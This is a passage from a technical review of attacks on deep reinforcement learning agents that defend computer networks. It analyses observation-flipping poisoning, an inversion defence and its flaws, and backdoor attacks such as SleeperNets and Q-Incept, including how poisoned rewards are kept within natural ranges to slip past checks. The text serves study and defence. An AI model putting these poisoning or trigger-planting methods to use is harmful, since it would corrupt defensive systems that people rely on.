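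As in the small network, the lists give the attacker information that a real black-box attacker would lack. The lists differ between the DDQN and A3C victims even though the attacker used the same kind of surrogate against both, so the difference presumably comes from how each victim behaved while the attacker was choosing freely. A real attacker would need to practise on the victim itself, or guess its algorithm and practise on a copy. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is not an effective defence, but their results support this only for keeping its weights secret.

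### What made the attack stronger or weaker

The attack worked against both agents and with both views. In a large share of runs, the agent either preserved fewer nodes or lost the server. Han and colleagues do not say how many runs they did.

The attack was generally more effective when the attacker had the wider view, and in most settings the agents preserved far fewer nodes. Han and colleagues reason that an attacker who sees more of the network can train a surrogate that resembles the victim more closely. They also suggest that the attack would be stronger if the attacker controlled more of the nodes where false readings do the most damage.

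But widening the view changes several things at once. It gives the attacker more routes to the server, which alone lowers the number of preserved nodes from 92 to 82 before any poisoning, and more nodes to choose from for its lists. Measuring how much the better surrogate contributes would require keeping the attacker's routes and lists fixed and varying only the part of the network on which the surrogate trains.

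Shorter lists made the attack weaker. Han and colleagues say this is because the attacker has fewer nodes to choose from and can poison fewer steps in each episode.

More surprisingly, in the runs with six candidates for false positives, one false reading of each kind per step did more harm than two of each. Han and colleagues say that one of each is likely to poison more training steps, but they do not explain how. Perhaps the agent isolates the nodes it wrongly believes compromised, so two false alarms per step use up the six candidates sooner.

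The result could also come from how the attacker hides compromised nodes. It has only two nodes to choose from for false negatives. If it must hide two at every step, it hides the same pair whenever both are compromised, and an agent may learn to correct for a falsification that never changes. With one false negative per step, the attacker can alternate between the two nodes.

Whatever the cause, the result means that the attacker's method is not the best available. An attacker allowed to flip four readings can choose to flip only two, so the best attack under the looser limit can't be weaker than the best under the tighter one. The method picks the flips that most disturb the agent's next action and ignores what follows. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the attacker's task as a decision problem in an environment that includes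 the victim. Solving that problem takes later steps into account, and the paper proves that planning can find the optimal attack in polynomial time. The damage that Han and colleagues measured is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access could do.

### Random flips do little

In an appendix, Han and colleagues compare four attacks using the 32-node network. The attacker had full access to the model, a full view of the network and no limit on which nodes it could choose. Each state attack added one false positive and one false negative per step.

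Random flips had almost no effect on the actions the agent finally learned. Another attack targeted the agent's rewards and used knowledge of the best action in each state. The attacker chose false readings that made the reward as low as possible when the agent took the best action, and as high as possible otherwise. This attack did less harm than suppressing the agent's preferred action, even though the attacker needed to know more.

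Random flips may be harmless only in this network. In *The MAL Simulator*, random errors badly hurt the Vejde agent, and preparing a version of it for noise barely helped. When 1% of readings were false, that version's average return was about −60,400, only about 2,100 better than the ordinary version's. With accurate readings, it was about −9,600, or 3,100 worse than the ordinary version's.

### The reward bonus fails in the larger network

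Raising positive rewards by 5% had helped in the small network but did not work well in the larger one. Han and colleagues give no figures or explanation for this.

The size of the network may be part of the reason. The 5% bonus cannot lift a reward above 1.0, so every reward above about 0.952 becomes exactly 1.0. In the simplest form of the reward formula, each node cut off from the server lowers the reward by 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. With 32 nodes, the cap removes only the difference between losing no nodes and losing one. With 100 nodes, the agent earns 1.0 after the bonus whether it loses no nodes or four, provided the attacker takes no new nodes at that step. The bonus would then hide the small differences the agent needs to learn. This calculation assumes that the researchers kept the cap and the 5% rate when they moved to the larger network.

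The attack had also become more powerful, with up to four false readings per step, up from two, and a fixed 5% bonus does not increase to match.

### Searching for the flipped readings

The inversion defence tries to run the attack backwards. The attacker starts from the true state s′ and looks for the false readings δ that most lower the value of the agent's preferred action a′. The defender starts from the falsified state s′ + δ and looks for a correction δ′ that raises the value again:

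attacker: δ = argmin Q(s′ + δ, a′)

defender: δ′ = argmax Q(s′ + δ + δ′, a′)

If all goes well, δ′ = −δ and the defender recovers the true state. The procedure for a DDQN agent is as follows:

1. The defender finds the action that the agent's network rates highest in the observed state.
2. It flips each node's reading in turn, computes the new value of that action, and restores the reading.
3. It keeps the flips that raise the value most, an equal number in each direction.
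4. It applies them and stores the corrected experience (s, a, s′ + δ + δ′, r′) for training.

If the attack targets A3C, the defender raises the action's probability instead of its value. The defender can store the corrected experience alone or with the uncorrected one.

The defender does not know which nodes the attacker can see or falsify, so it has to check all 100. It also has to guess how many readings are false. Han and colleagues tested the defence against the strongest attack they had found. In that attack, the attacker has the wider view and eight candidates for false positives, and it flips two readings in each direction. The defender assumed one, two or three false readings in each direction. In a fourth case, it assumed two when there was no attack.

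The number of wrong readings left in each training state depends on how many the defender flips and how well it chooses. These are the possible outcomes when the attacker is able to place all its false readings:

| Case | Flips by attacker | Flips by defender | Wrong readings left, at best | Wrong readings left, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender assumes too few | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Defender assumes the right number | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
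| Defender assumes too many | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| No attack | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without the defence, the attacker took the critical server in almost every run. With it, this happened in less than 30% of runs on average, and Han and colleagues judge the defence effective whether or not the defender guessed the right number. That is a large improvement, but most organisations would still find losing that server in up to 30% of runs unacceptable.

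Without an attack, the agents still learned the best actions in most runs. The DDQN agents that fell short preserved only one node fewer.

The defence's main drawback is that it slowed training considerably, because the defender runs the agent's network once for each of the 100 nodes for every new experience. The attacker has at most ten listed nodes to check and caused no obvious delay. Han and colleagues propose speeding up the defence by checking only the nodes where false readings do the most damage. The defender would first have to identify those nodes correctly, and an attacker could move to the unchecked nodes, though it would presumably do less harm there.

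### Why the search can correct the wrong readings

The symbol a′ can refer to different actions in the two formulas. For the attacker, it is the action to suppress, the one that the attacker's surrogate rates highest in the true state. The defender never sees the true state, so it uses the action that its own network rates highest in the falsified state. If the attack has changed which action the agent prefers, the two actions differ, and the defender looks for evidence in favour of the wrong one.

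Suppose that a network has four nodes. A and D are compromised, and B and C are clean. The attacker hides A and reports B as compromised. In the true state the agent would rate "isolate A" highest, at 0.8, but in the falsified state it prefers "isolate B", at 0.6. The defender assumes one false reading of each kind and tests these flips:

| Flip tested by the defender | Value of "isolate B" | Would the flip restore the truth? |
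|---|---|---|
| A marked compromised | 0.4 | Yes |
| C marked compromised | 0.65 | No |
| B marked clean | 0.1 | Yes |
| D marked clean | 0.7 | No |

Correcting either false reading lowers the value of "isolate B", because isolating B looks pointless if B is clean and less urgent if A is compromised. The defender instead marks C as compromised and D as clean, so all four readings are now wrong, including the two the attacker falsified.

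Even with the right action, the search can pick the wrong state. The true state is always among the candidates if the defender allows enough flips, because the defender can then undo exactly what the attacker did. But another candidate may give the action a higher value. If "isolate A" is worth 0.8 in the true state and 0.9 in a state where D looks clean, the defender will choose the state where D looks clean. An exhaustive search therefore never picks a state that gives the action a lower value than the true state does, and often picks one that gives it a higher value.

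This bias may partly explain why the defence works. Suppose "isolate B" is worth 0.75 when C and D are both flipped. With a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9, and ignoring the difference between DDQN's two networks, the training target for the previous action is 0.675, compared with 0.72 for the true state and 0.54 for the uncorrected false state. So the defence brings the target much closer to its proper value while making the observation less accurate. It would then act like the earlier reward bonus, except that the boost can be far larger than 5%.

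The case without an attack is some evidence for this explanation. In that case, the defender puts four wrong readings into every corrected state, as many as the strongest attack does, but the agent is hardly affected. When the attacker's four wrong readings lower the value of the agent's preferred action, the agent loses the server almost every time. The direction in which the errors push the agent's estimates seems to matter more than the number of errors. The comparison is weaker evidence if the defender also kept the uncorrected experiences, because half of the agent's training data would then have been accurate.

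Han and colleagues acknowledge that δ′ may not exactly match δ. They measure whether the defended agent protects the server, but not how often the corrected readings match the true ones, which would show whether the defence undoes the attack. A useful control would be a defence that leaves the observations alone and raises the training targets by the same amount.

### Corrections that depend on a poisoned model

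The defender chooses its corrections using the agent's own Q-values, which the attacker is trying to corrupt. If those values are wrong, the corrections will be wrong too, and the agent will train on them. The agent is most vulnerable at the start of training, when its estimates are still close to arbitrary but the attacker already has a finished surrogate. Later, an agent that has learned to prefer a bad action will search for readings that support that action.

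This spiral is not inevitable, as the under-30% figure shows, but it may explain some of the runs in which the defence failed. A defender could avoid it by choosing the corrections with a separate network trained on trusted data. The defender could also use that data to train the agent itself before exposing it to the attacker.

Han and colleagues tried another defence, which had a similar weakness. A DDQN agent first acts at random to collect experience, before its network starts learning. The defender used the data from this stage to build a mapping that compresses each observation into fewer dimensions, by factor analysis or principal component analysis. All later observations passed through this mapping, which the attacker did not know, before they reached the agent. If the attacker flipped only random readings during the first stage, even carefully chosen flips failed most of the time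 afterwards. Factor analysis gave the best results. But if the attacker chose its flips carefully from the beginning, it also poisoned the mapping, and the defence was useless.

The inversion defence also leaves the reward uncorrected. In one of the appendix attacks, the attacker picks false readings by their effect on the reward, so the reward must depend on what the detection system reports. A false alarm can therefore make a node look newly lost and bring a penalty. When the defender marks that node as clean again, the penalty stays in the stored experience, and the agent learns that its action led to a loss that is absent from the corrected state. Recomputing the reward from the corrected readings would fix this wherever the correction is right.

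### An attacker who knows about the defence

The attacker in these experiments behaves as if there were no defence. In 2018, Han and colleagues planned to study attackers who know about the defence and attack the defended model, but the larger-network study does not include such an attacker.

Such an attacker would judge each falsification by the state that remains after the defender's correction. The defence follows a fixed rule, so an attacker with a good surrogate could predict many of its corrections. It might prefer false readings that the search is likely to leave in place, or ones that lead the defender to add errors of its own, as in the four-node example. The attacker would need more computation and a surrogate close enough to the victim to make the same corrections. Randomising the number of flips could make the defence harder to predict but also cause more wrong corrections.

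*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tests a defence of already trained agents against an informed attacker. A detector flags suspicious observations, and a denoiser cleans them before the agent acts. The attacker treats the denoiser and the agent as a single model to mislead, and tries to keep its changes below the detector's alarm threshold. The same approach would suit the inversion defence, which has no detector and flips readings whether or not anything looks suspicious.

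McMahan and colleagues define the best defence as the one that performs best after the attacker has responded to it. They describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best reply. By that standard, a drop from almost 100% to under 30% against one fixed attack is weak evidence that the defence is good, because the attacker has not yet adapted to it.

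*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) instead proposes an agent that forms beliefs about which true states could lie behind a falsified observation, then chooses actions that keep its expected regret low across them. In the four-node example, such an agent could give some weight to the possibility that A is compromised even while A looks clean. The inversion defence commits to one corrected state, and if that state is wrong, the training data contains no record that it was uncertain. However, beliefs are hard to form during a causative attack, because an agent that is still learning has little reliable experience to base them on.

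### Little independent testing

There appears to be no published replication of the inversion defence, and no test of it on another network or by another group. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, reports that very few publications had looked at poisoning or test-time attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents that defend networks, but predicts that future attackers will use such attacks.

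*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that placing a gate in front of a defence system's disruptive actions cannot increase how often false alarms trigger them. The proof holds for the ordinary distribution of readings, but it gives no worst-case guarantee when an attacker manipulates the readings arbitrarily or poisons the data. It therefore leaves open the problem that Han and colleagues set out to handle.

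Later work has followed up the attack more than the defence. In 2023, Borchjes and colleagues took up the node-flipping method but returned to a 32-node network and gave the attacker a full view of it, along with access to the defender's model and experiences. They compared games with and without the poisoning, but did not include the inversion defence in the comparison.

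## Two deep Q-learning agents compared under attack in a capture-the-flag game

In the experiments by Han and colleagues, the intruder spread through the network by a fixed rule, and only the defender learned. Borchjes and colleagues, at the University of the Western Cape, made the intruder a learning agent too. In their 2023 study, a DDQN agent and a newer type of agent, N2D, took turns attacking and defending a 32-host network, first without poisoning and then with it. They concluded that DDQN is more vulnerable to poisoning than N2D. Their win counts support this conclusion, but the evidence is weak, and errors in the published tables and pseudocode make it hard to tell what the attack did.

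### The game

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen built the game for *Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning in Software-Defined Networks* (2022), an earlier comparison without poisoning. The emulated network has the same number of hosts, links and subnets as the 2018 network, the attacker again starts with three hosts, and the defender has the same 68 actions. The attacker tries to capture a flag on the critical server. It moves first and takes one host per turn, always a neighbour of a host it already holds.

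The defender starts with the maximum score and the attacker with zero. The attacker takes points from the defender as it gains hosts, and the defender regains points as it recovers those hosts. The attacker wins by capturing the server or overtaking the defender's score. The defender wins by clearing the infection, by cutting it off from the rest of the network, or by still being ahead when the turns run out.

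In 2022 the defender won all 20 games. Borchjes and colleagues thought both agents would learn more from a closer contest, so in 2023 they gave the attacker full observability and made small changes to the algorithms' parameters. Defenders then won 31 of 60 games before any poisoning and 26 of 60 with it. The earlier changes therefore seem to have reduced the defenders' win rate far more than the poisoning did.

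The attacker poisons the defender's experiences with a white-box version of the node-flipping attack. The paper does not state how many readings the attacker may flip at a time.

### How N2D learns

N2D is short for Neural Episodic Control to Deep Q-Network. Nishio and Yamane designed it in *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018) to speed up the early stage of training. *Neural Episodic Control* (2017) explains that a neural network has to learn slowly because a high learning rate makes new experience interfere with what the network already knows. An episodic memory can take in new experience much faster.

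The memory keeps a separate dictionary for each action. Each entry pairs a key hᵢ, which is a short numerical summary of a past state, with a value vᵢ, the estimated return from taking the action there. For a new state with summary h, the memory finds the most similar entries and averages their values:

Q_NEC(s, a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + c)

The small constant c prevents division by zero, and the weights add up to 1. If a lookup returns one entry with a squared distance of 1 and a value of 0.8, and another with a squared distance of 3 and a value of 0.4, the weights are about 0.75 and 0.25 and the estimate is about 0.7. A single good experience therefore affects the agent's choices in similar states almost at once.

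Such a memory takes a lot of storage and computation, so N2D gradually hands over to an ordinary DQN:

Q_N2D(s, a) = λ(t) Q_NEC(s, a) + (1 − λ(t)) Q_DQN(s, a)

The weight λ(t) falls linearly from 1 at the start to 0 at the change step, after which the network alone determines the action. Nishio and Yamane set the change step at two million steps and tested N2D only on Pong. N2D needed about three million steps to score more than 10 points, while double DQN needed more than 30 million.

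Borchjes and colleagues put the change step at 20% of the turn limit, so with limits of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 turns, the switch should come at turn 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. But the longest game under the 500,000-turn limit ended after 39,033 turns, and no set of ten games under that limit added up to 100,000. N2D therefore never reached the switch under that limit, whether the count restarted with each game or carried on. By Nishio and Yamane's formula, the memory would still have had a weight of about 0.6 at the end of the longest game. In a full 5,000-turn game, the network alone chooses the actions for the last 4,000 turns. The mixture of memory and network therefore differs between the three limits, which makes it hard to attribute any resistance N2D showed to the memory.

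### Who won

Each set consists of ten consecutive games. The table gives the number that the defender won:

| Defender | Attacker | Poisoning | 5,000 turns | 50,000 turns | 500,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2D | DDQN | No | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| N2D | DDQN | Yes | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| DDQN | N2D | No | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| DDQN | N2D | Yes | 7 | 1 | 1 |

N2D's total rose from 16 wins to 17, while DDQN's fell from 15 to 9, with all of that drop in the two longer sets. Borchjes and colleagues describe N2D as more resilient, but "more robust" would be more accurate because they did not test recovery.

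### Chance, opponents and other explanations

Borchjes and colleagues report no significance test for these results. Across its two longer sets, DDQN won 8 of 20 games without poisoning and 2 of 20 with it. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the wins at least this unevenly, gives a two-sided p of about 0.065, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even this p-value overstates the evidence, because these two sets were singled out for showing a drop. With all three sets included, p is about 0.19.

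Their conclusion also compares two agents, so the relevant test is whether DDQN's drop was larger than N2D's. For the two longer sets, an approximate test of that difference gives p of about 0.1.

These tests treat every game as independent, which is probably wrong. In 2022 each agent kept its memory from one game to the next, and the 2023 games appear to follow the same procedure. In the poisoned 50,000-turn set, N2D won the first six games and lost the last four. Only two of the 210 possible orders of six wins and four losses put all the wins together and all the losses together. A set of ten games may therefore be closer to one experiment than to ten, which would make the evidence weaker than these p-values indicate.

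The two defenders also faced different opponents, since N2D defended against a DDQN attacker and DDQN against an N2D attacker. In the two longer sets without poisoning, N2D attackers took about 2,400 turns on average to win, and DDQN attackers took more than 5,600. DDQN may have lost more games under poisoning because its opponent was better at exploiting a weakened defender. Comparing each defender with its own unpoisoned results does not remove this problem, because both defenders would have to face the same attacker.

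The attack may also have reached less of N2D's training data. The attack falsifies the next state, s′, which a DDQN agent stores with each experience. In Nishio and Yamane's design, N2D stores the state, the action and a finished training target, so there is no next state to falsify. Borchjes and colleagues' 2022 version of N2D uses the memory only on every other turn and stores ordinary DQN experiences on the rest. If the 2023 attack altered only the ordinary experiences, N2D would have received roughly half as much falsified data as DDQN. The 2023 paper does not explain how the attack handles the other kind.

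There is one good reason to expect N2D to resist this sort of attack, but it has little to do with memory. N2D's training target adds up the rewards of N steps before it relies on an estimate:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γᴺ maxₐ′ Q(sₙ, a′), with n = N

Suppose the attacker falsifies every state, and each estimate the agent looks up is too low by Δ. In a long game, an agent with one-step targets learns values that are too low by γΔ/(1 − γ), which is 99Δ for a discount γ of 0.99. With N = 10, the setting that Nishio and Yamane used, the error is γ¹⁰Δ/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 9.5Δ. Multi-step targets can therefore reduce the accumulated error about tenfold, though an error that affects all actions equally would not change the agent's choices. A DDQN agent can also use multi-step targets, and adding such an agent to the comparison would show whether N2D's memory contributes anything.

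### Errors in the tables and the pseudocode

The two poisoned 5,000-turn sets have different winners but identical turn counts: 40, 1,138, 99, 4,537 and 4,281, then 5,000 for each of the last five games. Two separate series between learning agents would almost never match like this, so at least one column of turn counts is probably a copying error.

The text does not make clear which set the numbers belong to. It gives N2D's average time to win as 4,845 turns, but the eight wins in the table average about 4,240. It also says DDQN won three games by isolating the attacker, but DDQN's table shows only two wins before the turn limit, while N2D's shows three. N2D's only improvement under poisoning, from 7 wins to 8, comes from this doubtful pair of sets. The stated averages for the longer sets do match the tables, so these mistakes do not directly cast doubt on DDQN's losses there.

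The printed attack is a more serious problem, because it confuses false positives with false negatives. When the attacker marks a clean node as compromised, Han and colleagues' original treats it as a possible false positive, but the 2023 version puts it on the list of false negatives. At the end, it sets every node on that list to clean, which these nodes already were. Compromised nodes are likewise reported as compromised, so the procedure, if followed literally, leaves the state unchanged. The check that should shorten a list when it exceeds the limit is also reversed, so it removes nodes from lists that are below the limit.

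The mix-up may have arisen because Han and colleagues write 1 for a compromised host, while Borchjes and colleagues write 1 for a clean one. Under the second encoding, someone could reasonably use "false negative" for a clean host that reads as 0, and the last two lines of the original attack would then undo the flips.

The actual program may well have been correct even though the printed pseudocode is not. If the program did follow the pseudocode, the sets with and without poisoning were the same experiment run twice, and DDQN's drop from 8 wins to 2 was chance. A count of the readings the attack changed would have ruled this out, but the paper does not report one.

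### Do longer games produce a more robust defender?

Many poisoned games lasted longer. Borchjes and colleagues see this as an advantage because longer games give the agents more training data, which the researchers expect will help produce a more robust algorithm. The total number of turns did rise under poisoning in all four of the longer sets, but this does not establish whether the defenders became more robust.

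In the 500,000-turn set, N2D's average time to win rose from 9,534 turns without poisoning to 15,593 with it. The higher average covers three wins, one of which took 39,033 turns, and excludes the seven games N2D lost. The other two wins averaged 3,874 turns, less than half the average without poisoning.

Extra data help an agent only if it can learn the right lessons from them, and here the extra data come from an attack meant to corrupt them. The DQN agents that trained under the heaviest attacks in Breakout and Pong played badly even on clean frames. The attacker also learns from a long game. In its poisoned 500,000-turn set, DDQN won the first game after 27,641 turns, its longest game as a defender in any set. It then lost nine games in a row, none longer than 8,214 turns, so if the first game made DDQN more robust, it helped the opponent more.

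The researchers could have tested the idea properly by stopping all training and setting the poisoned and unpoisoned defenders against the same fixed attackers, first with true readings and then with false ones. They instead proposed other extensions, including a black-box attacker and one with only a partial view. Borchjes's (2024) thesis on the same two algorithms, *Adversarial deep reinforcement learning for autonomous cyber defense in software defined networks*, again calls for continued testing.

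### Where researchers test network-defence agents now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly compared network-defence agents on shared simulations. The most widely used are the CAGE challenges, public competitions to build a defender, which run on a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three challenges. In the first two, a single agent defends a small company network, and in the third, several agents protect a network of drones. In the fourth, CAGE 4, a team of agents defends a larger company network against a scripted attacker.

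A shared simulator makes results easier to check, and Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report several bugs in CAGE 2, the second challenge, in *CybORG++*. Some defensive actions do not work as intended, and only certain types of attack reliably affect the reward. The defender's observations also sometimes miss a successful attack, which gives some hosts a much lower detection rate than others and means that agents trained in CAGE 2 have been learning from unintended false negatives.

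Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the newest challenge using its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Scores are negative because the simulator deducts points when users lose work, services become unreachable or the attacker does damage. It also deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine restored, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. This penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss in the standard setting. It also accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points separating the two defenders, so most of the gap reflects how often each one restores machines.

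Restoring a machine takes five steps, and the simulator ignores any order an agent receives while busy and gives no error message. It still applies the penalty for the ignored order. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this by checking whether they are busy, but the challenge's documented observation does not include that information. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check, its score fell by about 100 points per episode.

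Scores also depend on luck, because KEEP chooses its actions partly at random and the official test does not fix the random numbers. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's episode scores to these random choices and their consequences. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the leaderboard.

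Attacks on CAGE 4 defenders can lower their scores far more than that. *Trident* (2026) generated new attackers and ran them against trained agents. A retrained copy of KEEP averaged about −202 against the standard attacker and −2,084 against the strongest generated one. These attackers change their tactics but don't interfere with the agent's training, so the result measures how well a trained policy performs against an unfamiliar opponent.

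There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker flips a CAGE defender's readings during training to make it defend badly, as Han and colleagues did in their own network. Researchers may already have tried a different kind of attack on a CAGE defender, the backdoor attack, which poisons training to plant a hidden response to a trigger. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which develops one such attack, advises developers to isolate their training systems to make them hard for outsiders to reach.

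A poisoning experiment in CAGE 4 would need many training runs, both with and without the attack. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three random seeds and no poisoning, and the average scores ranged from about −317 to −190. With only one run in each condition, a gap of 100 points could easily come from the choice of seed.

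## Planting hidden triggers in training observations

The attacks on network-defence agents lowered overall performance, so a defender could notice them by watching the score. Under a backdoor attack, the agent behaves and scores normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. It then takes an action the attacker chose in advance. To plant this response, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training observations and usually alters the accompanying rewards or actions.

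In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato planted a backdoor in an agent trained with PPO to defend the CAGE 2 network. When the trigger appeared, the agent did nothing 93% of the time.

### Why a normal score does not clear an agent

In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues describe what they believe were the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on six Atari games with an advantage actor-critic method, using a small patch in the top left corner of the screen as the trigger. To make the trigger cause one chosen action, they poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. An untargeted version, in which the trigger made the agent act at random, needed more poisoned states.

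For Breakout, they measured how many states passed, on average, before the agent lost a life:

| Agent | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 723 | 613 |
| Targeted backdoor, attacker alters actions and rewards | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted backdoor, attacker alters rewards only | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted backdoor | 20 | 741 |

Without the trigger, the four agents are practically indistinguishable, because the differences between them are small compared with the variation from one life to the next. Ordinary testing can't reveal the backdoor, however long the test, because the game never draws the patch. All four agents would pass the clean-frame test that exposed the damage in Behzadan and Munir's heavily attacked agents.

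Searching for the trigger is also impractical. Later experiments often used a checkerboard of 6 by 6 pixels. A tester who knew its position and that every pixel was black or white would still have 2³⁶ patterns to try, or about 69 billion. The network may respond to patterns similar to the trigger, which would make the search easier, but probably not enough to make it practical.

### Making the wrong action pay

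If the attacker only adds a trigger patch, the agent still receives the true rewards and sees the true consequences of its actions, so it learns that a screen with the patch is worth the same as one without it. For the trigger to work, the attacker also has to make the target action look better than the other actions when the patch is present.

Kiourti and colleagues planted triggers by fixing the agent's reward in triggered states at +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. Their stronger attacker, such as a company that trains agents for customers, could also replace the agent's actions. The weaker attacker controlled only the training environment but did almost as much damage in Breakout.

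Fixed rewards fail when the target action gives up too much future reward. In an example adapted from the inception paper, an agent can either stay and earn 1 at every later step, or quit and earn nothing. With a discount of 0.9, staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent to quit when it sees the trigger. If the attacker sets the reward to +1 for quitting and −1 for staying, quitting is worth 1 and staying is still worth 8, so the agent stays.

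Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that no fixed reward works in every environment. They construct one in which later states also carry the trigger and give the same bonus. Raising the bonus then increases the value of both choices in the same proportion, so the agent still ignores the target action. In another, the agent takes a longer route to the finish to collect more bonuses, which worsens its ordinary play. The longer route is better for the agent only if the discount factor is above 1 − β, where β is the share of poisoned states. TrojDRL poisons 0.025% of states, so the discount factor would have to exceed 0.99975. The proof does not show how common such environments are.

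After each episode, their own attack, SleeperNets, calculates what the agent earned after each triggered state and subtracts that amount from the reward in that state. This cancels out the later consequences, leaving only a bonus for the target action. In the example, the reward for staying becomes −9, so staying is worth 0 and quitting is worth 1. The attack also corrects the reward one step earlier to keep the values of ordinary states unchanged. If the attacker knows these values exactly, the best policy in the altered problem takes the target action in every triggered state and plays optimally elsewhere. This guarantee assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that training finds the best policy.

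In tests on PPO agents in six environments, with three runs each, SleeperNets's best results from several settings had the agents taking the target action 100% of the time in every environment. In Highway Merge, a driving simulation, the rewards-only version of TrojDRL reached 57%, but SleeperNets averaged no more than 34% there when the bonus was small.

### Keeping the rewards believable

A simple range check would catch a reward of −9 when ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. The clipping that DQN normally applies would also change it to −1, and staying would then be worth 8. Clipping would not change TrojDRL's original rewards of +1 and −1, but a range check would still catch the −1 in a game that never gives negative rewards.

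The inception attack avoids this problem by falsifying the record of what the agent did. Suppose the agent stayed. After the episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded state, changes "stay" to "quit", and sets the reward to the highest value that occurs naturally. In this record, quitting earns a reward of 1 and then everything that staying earns, so it appears to be worth 10. The attacker trains its own DQN on the agent's experience to find good actions to relabel.

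Rathbun, Oprea and Amato compared their version, Q-Incept, with the two earlier attacks on PPO agents while holding all rewards within the range seen so far. The table gives the share of triggered states in which the agent took the target action, averaged over five training runs:

| Environment | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
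| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE 2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Enforcing the natural range is therefore a simple and often effective defence against the older attacks, but it does little against Q-Incept. Breakout is easy to poison, probably because a single wrong move seldom matters in that game. In CAGE 2, Q-Incept's success rate fell below 5% when the researchers left out the relabelling.

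The CAGE 2 trigger was an extra bit appended to the agent's observation, with no other meaning. On a real network, an attacker would have to get such a bit into the agent's input or find a combination of ordinary readings that never otherwise occurs. The experiment does not show that an attacker could do either.

### Poisoning fewer states

*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of poisoned steps by choosing them more carefully. The attacker uses a simulator to estimate Q-values and poisons only states where the target action is much worse than the best one. The attacker also adjusts the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game. In four Atari games, poisoning 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps made the agents take the target action every time. The paper does not name the agents' learning algorithm,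 but its mention of the victim's "advantage function" suggests an actor-critic method.

Careful timing also helps the attacker once the agent is in use. In Breakout, the attacker showed the trigger in only 0.47% of observations, and the agent's score fell by 85%.

Cui and colleagues call BadRL a black-box attack because the attacker does not know the learning algorithm. But Rathbun and colleagues point out that adjusting the trigger requires gradients from the agent's policy network, so the attacker must be able to read the model. When they tested BadRL on PPO agents with an ordinary trigger, it succeeded 99% of the time in Breakout but only 0.2% of the time in Highway Merge. Wrong actions may be hardest to teach in the states where they do the most harm.

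### One small test on DQN agents

In the experiments covered here, the only victims known to be value-based are DQN agents that learned Q*bert, in an appendix to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. The results are averages over five runs with Q-Incept:

| Share of data poisoned | Target action taken when triggered | Score without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13,724 |
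| 0.5% | 92.6% | 14,092 |
| 1.0% | 88.5% | 13,574 |

A backdoor can work on a DQN agent without lowering its ordinary score. The drop from 92.6% to 88.5% is about one standard deviation and may be due to chance.

The replay buffer made the attack harder against DQN than against PPO, which discards each batch of experience after using it. By the time a DQN agent trains on a stored record, the attacker's choice of which action to relabel may be out of date. The researchers therefore poisoned experiences after the agent had drawn them from the buffer, which requires more access than a man-in-the-middle attacker has.

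Poisoning 0.03% of steps gave a 98% success rate against PPO in the same game. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a DQN agent can train on one experience several times. The DQN results, which the paper calls preliminary, cover one game and one attack. Rathbun and colleagues describe how SleeperNets could place its records in a DQN agent's replay buffer, but they tested it only on PPO.

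### Tampered components, weights and simulators

An attacker may not need to break into the training run. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in the rollout buffer, a software component that holds an actor-critic agent's recent experience. Developers often take such components from public libraries without inspecting them. Retraining the agent doesn't remove the backdoor unless the developer also replaces the component.

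Under this attack, TrojanentRL, triggered agents took the target action 97% of the time in Pong but only 23% to 31% of the time in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. Vyas and colleagues did not try the same attack on a DQN agent's replay buffer, which would be an obvious target.

Their second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of PPO agents that have already been trained. It turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch that responds to the trigger, and it needs no training data. It succeeded at least 99% of the time in six Atari games. A user who downloads the agent faces the same problem as with a causative attack, although InfrectroRL is not one.

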